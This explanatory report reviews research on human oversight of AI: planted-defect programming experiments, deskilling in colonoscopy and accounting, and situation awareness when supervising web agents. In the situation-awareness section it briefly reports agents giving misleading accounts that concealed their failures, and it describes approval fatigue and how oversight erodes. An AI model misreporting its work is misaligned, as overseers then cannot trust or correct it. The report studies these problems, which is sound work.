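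Participants repaired the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51.4%). Almost no one had relied on the automatic checks alone, so the researchers traced what people did in each task and where their checking failed.

| Stage reached on silent-defect tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 33 (91.7%) | 32 (91.4%) |
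| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 18 (50.0%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 (41.7%) | 20 (57.1%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (30.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Repaired the defect (including two repairs made without the middle stages) | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

One task shows why extensive checking achieved little. The agent had to write code to add up a member's charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test. A participant who entered an approved charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance where it should have been zero.

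Participants left 43 silent defects unrepaired. In six of these cases they did no extra checking, and in 23 they checked only in a generic way, such as by asking the agent to check its own code. In five they tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but misinterpreted that evidence. In the last four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Most of the failures therefore came from not knowing what to test. The last four are the clearest sign that intervening is a separate skill, since those participants knew the code was wrong.

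The share of silent defects that people repaired rose with Python skill, from 16.7% among beginners to 39.1% among intermediate programmers and 57.1% among advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did.

The groups are small, however. Six beginners and seven advanced programmers each did two silent-defect tasks, so their percentages represent two repairs in 12 tasks and eight in 14. Participants also rated their own skill. Across all 36 people, the correlation between skill and success was moderate (0.34) and only just statistically significant. The direction is believable, but another sample could easily give quite different percentages. The results also depended heavily on the choice of defects, since participants repaired 75% in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

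The result for experience with agents suggests that frequent use of a tool does not by itself teach people where it fails, but this reading is uncertain because the researchers planted the defects. Someone who knew the typical mistakes of real coding agents may have had no chance to use that knowledge. The experiment is therefore a poor test of knowledge of the system, although it is a good test of domain expertise.

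Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so an organisation can't count on beginners to ask for help when a task is beyond them.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and none of them were in the first, so differences between the people could explain part of the gap. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (38.9% and 40%). If the brief effect is real, it is mainly a matter of attention rather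 than skill, because people's Python ability would not drop after one correct task.

### Do experts resist wrong advice better?

Much of the early evidence on this question comes from medicine. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on clinical decision aids, also led by Gaube, among studies in which people failed to detect wrong outputs or intervene effectively. A second experiment led by Gaube, in 2023, found that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from correct, explained AI advice when reviewing X-rays. Sterz and colleagues cite this second experiment to support the idea that physicians with a lot of expertise in a disease may better recognise when a system gets the diagnosis wrong.

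These experiments predate today's AI systems, and the 2023 result is not about oversight. A non-specialist who follows every recommendation will do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong, so researchers have to look at cases with wrong advice to find out whether expertise helps with oversight.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment in education, compares tutors with lay participants recruited online, who all made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. It measures over-reliance by how often people were wrong on questions the AI got wrong. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and lay participants on 75.5%. Tutors also did better on this measure when the AI highlighted relevant passages, with or without written reasoning. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasoning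 without highlights.

They did not differ significantly without AI suggestions either. The tutors therefore did better on these questions mainly when the AI suggested a wrong answer. Perhaps they trusted their own judgment more, or noticed that the suggestion didn't fit. But their advantage was modest, and even the tutors got about two in three of these questions wrong when they saw the AI's answer. People who received wrong suggestions made more mistakes on these questions than people who worked without AI.

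The programming and tutoring results both show that domain expertise helps but is not enough. Advanced programmers still missed six of their 14 silent defects. An employer who appoints a qualified overseer has met one requirement for good oversight, but should still expect that person to let many errors through.

### Teaching people where a system fails

An overseer who knows where a system tends to fail can check those cases more closely. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching. Let W be all the outputs that the system got wrong in a test, C all those it got right, and G a group of outputs with a common feature, such as scans taken after surgery. Then:

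coverage = (number of outputs in both G and W) ÷ (number in W)

error ratio = (number in both G and W) ÷ (number in both G and C)

Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. Suppose the CT tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. If 120 of the scans followed surgery and the tool got 30 of those wrong, the pattern has a coverage of 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and an error ratio of 30 ÷ 90, or 0.33. A radiologist who knows this can check those 120 scans closely and could catch 30 of the 50 errors. A vague pattern such as "difficult scans" might cover more errors, but it would also include so many correct outputs that it would hardly narrow the search.

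Stringham and colleagues applied these measures to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They treated a pattern as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three such cases wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of school mathematics problems grouped by topic, the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now old, and other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns. But the comparison suggests that a better model leaves trainers with fewer patterns to teach, and that an overseer who learns all of them may still be unprepared for most of the remaining errors.

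Mozannar and colleagues had tried such teaching earlier, in 2023. After the lesson, people classified images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model, but they did not answer exam-style questions more accurately with help from an LLM. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the automatic method for finding failure patterns had described them poorly. They also suspected a problem with measuring success only by final answers, which depend on domain expertise as well as on what a person has learned about the system. A person may correctly realise that the AI is likely to be wrong about a statistics problem and still be unable to solve it, and this measure hides what that person has learned.

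They therefore repeated the lesson with 20 people and asked them to predict when the LLM would fail. Participants judged the same 20 questions before and after learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen participants improved, and the average effect was large. People without graduate training in computer science gained the most.

The lesson also made some predictions worse. Prediction accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. In the subjects where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. A radiologist who learns that a tool is less accurate after surgery could make the same mistake by doubting every finding in a patient who once had an operation. The experiment shows that people can learn failure patterns and that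 a badly understood pattern can do harm, but it was small, drew on doctoral students and their friends, and compared people only with their own earlier answers.

Watching a system make mistakes does not necessarily teach people where it makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI system to produce diagrams and introduced errors at rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the system less, but the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of errors on easy tasks and on hard ones. Using a system less is a crude precaution because people also lose outputs that would have been correct. To be selective, an overseer needs to know which cases are risky as well as how often the system fails.

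### Practice on deliberately faulty outputs

Trainers can also let overseers practise on faulty outputs. Sterz and colleagues, citing a 2008 study of automated aids in process control, report that people who encounter system errors in training can become better at spotting them later on the real system. They add that the benefits of training seem inconsistent across the research.

The second round of the programming experiment resembles this kind of training. By then, participants had worked on one silently flawed solution and had learned whether they had missed anything. Their success rate nearly doubled, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. They improved most clearly at recognising the defect. More of their checks also addressed relevant risks and produced useful evidence, but neither increase was statistically significant.

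Feedback may well have caused the improvement, but the experiment can't establish that because every participant received it. Some of the gain could have come from participants getting used to the tasks and the software, or from their becoming more suspicious. One participant reported failing a task that had seemed to go well, concluding that there might be a trap, and checking more thoroughly in the second round. In signal detection terms, such a person may have lowered their threshold for intervening without getting any better at telling faulty code from sound code. More suspicion helps in an experiment where one task in three has a silent defect, but it could produce many false alarms in a hospital where the tool is wrong on one scan in 20.

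Training material should therefore mix faulty outputs with sound ones, and trainers should tell overseers about their false alarms as well as their misses. A radiologist could work through 40 old scans with known diagnoses, including some in which the tool mistook calcium for blood and others in which it correctly flagged a bleed beside a calcium deposit. Gaube and colleagues recommend training that directs overseers' attention to the relevant cues, and feedback on past outcomes to help them interpret those cues. In routine work, such feedback is often late or missing, and the radiologist may never learn what the patient turned out to have.

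Practice on faulty outputs teaches people to detect errors, but they may still be unable to respond to them. Sterz and colleagues note that training can also teach particular manoeuvres that increase an overseer's causal power. At the hospital, staff would rehearse the whole response, including correcting the report, telephoning the emergency doctors, switching the tool off and working without it. This third kind of skill has the least evidence, because the experiments above mostly measure whether people notice errors or follow wrong advice.

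Some things did not improve with practice. Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 between rounds, even though they had just seen their results. Practice also cannot prepare people for a fault that nobody has discovered, and lessons based on past errors may mislead overseers once the vendor has retrained the tool.

### Domain experts or oversight specialists?

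People who know the task and people trained to supervise AI are both typical choices for the oversight role, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), which calls the second group oversight experts.

The main argument for using domain experts is that they can judge an individual output on the spot. A radiologist who doubts a flag can look at the scan and decide whether the flag is right, using information the tool didn't have, such as what the surgeon said by phone. The results for programmers and tutors support using domain experts. But they are expensive, and if they redo every case, the organisation loses most of the time it hoped to save with AI. Their expertise may also fade if the AI does most of their work.

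Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers from student tests, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points where the AI was weak, for example, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They could grade the tests themselves, but to use these approaches they also needed to know more about the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions.

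Oversight specialists would already have that skill. They know how to read error statistics, notice when a system's performance is drifting and plan a test. One team can also oversee several AI tools. Specialists may be more independent, too. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose roles conflict, because the manager must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the ranking. A separate overseer would not face that conflict. But specialists often cannot tell whether a particular output is right, and their statistics depend on a domain expert having established the correct answers.

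Neither Faas and colleagues nor Gaube and colleagues test the two models against each other, so the choice has to depend on what each job requires. Correcting single outputs in real time calls for domain experts. Systemic oversight, which means looking for trends across many cases, suits specialists better, as long as domain experts supply reliable diagnoses for comparison. The specialists can then base training for the domain experts on the trends they find.

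A small clinic that can afford only one overseer would usually do better to teach a radiologist about the tool than to teach an AI specialist radiology, because learning to read head scans takes longer than learning how the tool fails. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, participants learned a set of failure patterns, though imperfectly, and took both tests in no more than 75 minutes.

### What Article 4 of the AI Act requires

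EU law treats general knowledge of AI separately from the competence of overseers. Article 4 of the AI Act covers "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk.

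The July 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but the new text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

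Organisations must still take measures, and a standard course for everyone may not be enough. The measures must take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which the organisation uses the system, and the people on whom it uses it. The duty also covers non-employees who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The Commission and the member states must help organisations comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

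The European Union explains in the recitals to the amendment that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and made compliance more burdensome, particularly for smaller businesses. This reasoning is fair for a shop that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements, but weaker for a hospital, where a gap in one radiologist's knowledge can delay a patient's treatment.

Article 26(2) sets a stricter standard of competence for overseers of high-risk systems, but it will not apply to the CT tool before August 2028. Until then, the AI Act requires the hospital to help its radiologists learn about AI, but not to ensure that any of them can recognise the tool's mistakes.

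## Whether relying on AI erodes the skills that oversight needs

An overseer who has the right skills when an AI tool arrives may not have them five years later. Some researchers expect this to happen precisely because the tool works well. Their argument has four steps:

1. Overseers need expertise in the task to notice and correct an AI system's errors.
2. People acquire that expertise by doing the task, and keep it by continuing to do it.
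3. An AI system that takes over the task also takes over the practice.
4. So the more successfully people rely on an AI system, the less able they become to oversee it.

The experiments with programmers and tutors support the first premise, though the experts in both still missed many errors. The argument is weaker where it relies on a premise missing from the list, that the work people still do alongside the AI, such as checking its output, gives them too little practice to stay competent. For example, a radiologist who studies every scan before looking at the tool's flags still gets practice reading scans.

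### From control rooms to AI agents

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can erode operators' skills in industrial plants. Engineers automated the controls because they considered human operators unreliable, but still expected them to take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when it fails. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

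Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that people understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would never get that experience. The most successful systems rarely need a person to intervene, so they might need the most spending on training.

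Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents produce more plans and actions than a person can follow, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. This gives them less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they see. Some developers supervise agents that write in a programming language new to them.

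Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers train AI systems partly on signals of human approval. If weary overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident-sounding plans that are harder to check. Overseers would then get worse at their job as it became harder.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing does damage in itself, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". This goes further than Bainbridge, who argued that people lose the skills they don't use. Mitchell and colleagues support their claim with a review of other people's research, some of it only loosely related to oversight. For example, they cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, which is far from showing that a radiologist will miss more bleeds. They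 also discuss fatigue from repeated approvals, but that is a problem of attention, and rest may cure it.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors did without such a tool after they had become used to it. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and, for a separate trial, switched it on or off depending on the date.

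The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done with it switched off in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

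The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have been the only cause, or a cause at all. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged this caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they can't rule out that busier doctors hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

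The results with the tool switched on also raise doubts about whether lost skill explains the decline. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would lower the later detection rates both with and without the tool, whereas lost skill would lower the assisted rate only if the tool did not make up for it.

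Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against other explanations on the grounds that the doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time. They suspect that reliance on the tool left doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it. A lapse in motivation or focus could reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

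*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a looser measure than counting those in which the doctor found an adenoma.

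| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest decline is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Poland (odds ratio 0.69) looks less likely. The inexperienced doctors' result is harder to interpret because they gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

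Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer has to step in during a period of regular AI use, without months of unaided work in which to recover.

A study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas over three years at one centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI tool.

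### How an accounting firm forgot what its software did

The damage was clearer at an accounting firm in Northern Europe, where people had relied on automation for seven years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the case from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. From 2008 the firm used software that calculated depreciation on clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery and produced finished reports for the tax office. These calculations are difficult because depreciation in a company's accounts often differs from depreciation for tax, and the differences build up over the years.

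The software was reliable, and the accountants gradually stopped thinking about how it reached its figures. They sent its reports to the tax office without checking them further, although they were legally responsible for them. When the office asked questions, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested replies.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions. The accountant responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the accountants hadn't realised that the old software did this for them. The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to work out the correct figures.

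Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a vicious circle. Automation makes the work easier, and its good results make people complacent. They pay less attention to what it does, let their own knowledge go out of date and check its output less. As their skills fade, doing the work by hand becomes harder, so they have more reason to rely on the automation. Managers also become complacent, because good results give them no reason to enforce training.

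The evidence consists of people's recollections at a single firm, with no tests of skill before and after. The software also seems to have followed set rules, unlike an AI tool that learns from data. But the case helps with the argument's missing step. The accountants were officially checking the reports throughout those seven years, but the checking didn't preserve their skills because they had stopped doing it seriously, and nobody noticed until the software was gone.

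### Skills that people never acquire

Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived. They could handle standard cases but had never learned the finer points that a senior colleague once knew. Bainbridge worried about later operators like them. A person who has lost a skill can refresh it and may at least sense that something is missing, whereas someone who never had it must learn the task from the beginning, perhaps in a workplace where nobody does it by hand any more.

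Researchers can study this problem in randomised trials by assigning beginners to learn with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided, so their good practice results had hidden that they were learning less.

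*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 29 programming students who had AI help and 26 who did not. The AI group scored much higher on the coding tasks (0.89 against 0.69 out of 1) but lower on quizzes about the material, both immediately afterwards and later. In the later quiz, 12 of the 29 could not recall any of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26. However, the AI group spent about half as long on one task (5.9 minutes against 11.4), so less time with the material may explain part of the gap. Recalling code is also a different skill from finding faults in it.

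Short-term use of AI does not always reduce understanding. In the experiment reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people scored almost the same on a quiz about a piece of code with AI help (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). The help did make the work more demanding. People reacted 11.2% more slowly on a test of mental workload when they had it, and they were still slower during the quiz, when they no longer had the AI.

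Whether relying on AI erodes skills may depend largely on how people use it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer rapid retries. The results are consistent with some people using AI to add to their practice and others using it to replace practice, with only the first group doing well when a contest bans AI. However, the data are observational, and programmers who had simply improved would also succeed more often at the first attempt.

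### Reasons to expect less harm

Some lost skills don't matter, such as changing gears by hand when the car does it, an example from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. For oversight, a skill still matters if someone needs it to recognise the AI's errors, correct them or do the task when the system is down. A radiologist therefore always needs to know what a bleed looks like, and can safely forget how to sort a worklist by urgency only if the hospital has another way to sort it during an outage.

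An organisation can also keep a skill in a few people or buy it in when necessary. The accounting firm eventually bought it in, and this worked in an emergency. If the firm did this permanently, it would depend on a vendor to find faults in the vendor's own product.

The third premise is too general, because AI does not always take over the practice. In a trial with 968 people, also covered in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports the largest learning gains for people who used the teaching system it presents, whether they started with little or a lot of knowledge. In its programming version, learners write and run their own code, and the system does not give them complete solutions.

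But withholding answers is not enough. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, novices who received only reflection prompts often could not act on them.

Evidence from medical training is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials and finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI assistance. It does not show whether they later do better without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

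Checking might also be a separate skill that grows with use, so people could lose some ability to do the task but become better at judging the AI's work. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), 80% of students agreed that having an AI review their code had improved their coding and prepared them to review code in future. But the programmers who missed defects were mostly confident too, and those who often used AI agents were not detectably better at finding them. Using AI without feedback may therefore teach people little about checking its work.

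Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the person tries to keep up, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they aren't evidence of how well people are adapting.

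### What it costs to keep the skills

The most direct remedy is regular work without the AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly take manual control in every shift, and Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task unaided. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a shift and the tool saves two minutes on each, reading every tenth scan without it would add 12 minutes to the shift.

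Having doctors practise without AI may harm patients more than it burdens the hospital. The risk appears greatest with beginners, who also need the practice most. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If AI explains the whole difference, then in every 100 unaided examinations they would miss polyps in seven or eight patients that AI would have helped them find. The experienced doctors showed no gain from AI, so their patients would lose little.

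A hospital can avoid some of this loss of skill by asking radiologists to record their own finding before they see the tool's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this "pre-commitment" mainly to stop the AI's answer from influencing the person's judgment, but it also keeps people practising on every case. The patient still benefits from the tool as a second reader. But the hospital gives up most of the time it hoped to save, and the method doesn't suit a live procedure such as colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

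Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This requires enough qualified staff and a timetable that gives everyone regular unaided work. The Polish centres did something similar by accident, because their trial switched the AI off on some days. In the second period, 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) took place without AI, yet unaided detection was lower than before. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work did not prevent it. If something else caused it, the study is not evidence of erosion. The study had no group that used AI every day, so it cannot show whether rotation limited any loss of skill.

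Simulated failures let people practise taking over without putting anyone at risk. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators who need fast and accurate reactions must train on an expensive, realistic one. She recommends teaching general strategies for faults that nobody has foreseen. She advises against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

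Mitchell and colleagues propose instead planting known errors in an agent's output. Overseers who miss the errors would get a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

People do not always use the opportunities they are given to maintain their skills. The accounting software could show how it had processed the data, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm also ran internal training, but one accountant recalled tuning out because the software already handled the matter. After the failure, managers made external training compulsory, held workshops on example cases and had the accountants write their own manuals. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm had dropped the software. So people can recover lost skills, but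 these accountants did so slowly, after the errors had reached clients, and because they had to do the work by hand again.

None of these studies shows that measures meant to maintain skills preserve the ability to intervene. A hospital group could test this by randomly assigning some radiologists to regular unaided sessions and, after a year, testing all of them on scans that the tool had misread and on a shift without the tool. In the meantime, a hospital can at least test how well its radiologists read scans before it installs an AI tool, and repeat the test every year with the tool switched off. Their everyday results won't reveal a decline because, as Yao points out about programmers, two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired.

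## Situation awareness: noticing, understanding and anticipating what the system does

A radiologist whose skills are intact may still not know what the AI tool has just done to a scan. An overseer has to build situation awareness again for each case and can lose it partway through.

### Three levels and how each one fails

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and other operators of complex machines, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and predicting what will happen next. Someone who misses a fact at the first level will usually go wrong at the higher levels, but a person can also perceive all the facts and misunderstand them.

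A small task for an AI agent illustrates noticing, understanding and anticipating. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over the browser, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

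The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and put in an estimate. Only three participants noticed. The others failed at level 1 because they did not know the figure was an estimate.

The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. A person could read the agent's daily price correctly but fail at level 2 by not realising that it applied to only one date and that the saving therefore depended on when the family went. Three participants noticed the variation, and they wanted three different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

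The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents get a discount. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. Both asked for resident prices, but at least one of them didn't get them. A user who asks for the discount and then turns to other work, wrongly expecting the next total to include it, has failed at level 3. If that user then lets the agent buy the passes, the family will pay the non-resident price.

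Each failure needs a different fix. A label reading "estimated" next to the youth price would help at level 1, and a note that prices vary by date would help at level 2. At level 3, the user needs a preview of what the agent will do with the figures.

### Skill, displayed information and the feeling of control

Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible failure of awareness. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots who fly the aircraft know that both settings exist, and this lasting knowledge counts as a skill. But this crew may not have known which setting was active at that moment. More autopilot training would not necessarily have prevented this, but a display on which the two settings looked very different might have.

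Displaying information does not ensure that people notice it, however. Magentic-UI's users also asked it to collect every appetizer with tuna from a recipe site. In most of the wrong results, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer recipes. Users could have noticed this because the section's heading was visible, but the agent's list seemed complete.

Gaube and colleagues point out that relevant cues may be hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems, and that a delay in displaying a cue shortens the time left to intervene. With AI agents, the displayed information can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of what they had done, including reports that concealed failures. Someone who reads such a report closely will form a more detailed false picture than someone who skims it.

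Feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone notices, understands and anticipates what a system does. Someone who has clicked "approve" a hundred times can easily feel in charge, even if they didn't read what they were approving. Confidence is also a poor guide. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers who missed silent defects were mostly sure that the code was right.

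### How awareness fades

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and began to study it in radar operators during the Second World War. Gaube and colleagues write that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Having to judge each scan protects radiologists fairly well from this decline, but people watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles lack that protection.

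AI agents can wear people down in the opposite way, by frequently asking for their input. Many agents use approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse the next action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which discusses the company's coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Here the person is busy, but nearly every prompt looks like the last one, so clicking becomes a habit. Mitchell and colleagues add that users are supposed to judge the safety of each step while also trying to get their own work done.

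People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare, even just after a break. A baggage screener who expects a weapon in one bag in ten looks longer and reacts to weaker signs than one who expects a weapon in one bag in 100,000. A break may reverse the vigilance decrement, but it does not remove the tendency to miss rare faults, because the faults remain just as rare.

Automation bias can affect people who are fully alert, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, they follow the system although other evidence contradicts it. A Magentic-UI user was ordering pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The user read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two.

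With agents, the bias often leads people to trust something that stands in for the work. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and that chatbot users take fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Because reviewing the plan is still a form of checking, people may not notice that they have stopped looking at the agent's actions.

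People also lose awareness of a task when they supervise an automated process instead of doing the task themselves, and they are slow to recover when the process fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. SA Technologies divides it into detecting that something has failed and then working out what state the system is in. The second part can take longer. For example, a developer can tell at once that an agent has broken a program after 200 changes, but may need all afternoon to find out what went wrong.

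In the classic experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then let it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while working with the automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing. To choose a route themselves, people have to compare the options and remember why they rejected some of them, but they can watch every step of a route they are given without doing either.

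Losing situation awareness differs from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which takes months or years. An expert who could do the whole task by hand can lose track of what the system is doing in an hour, and can catch up by studying the situation, if there is time.

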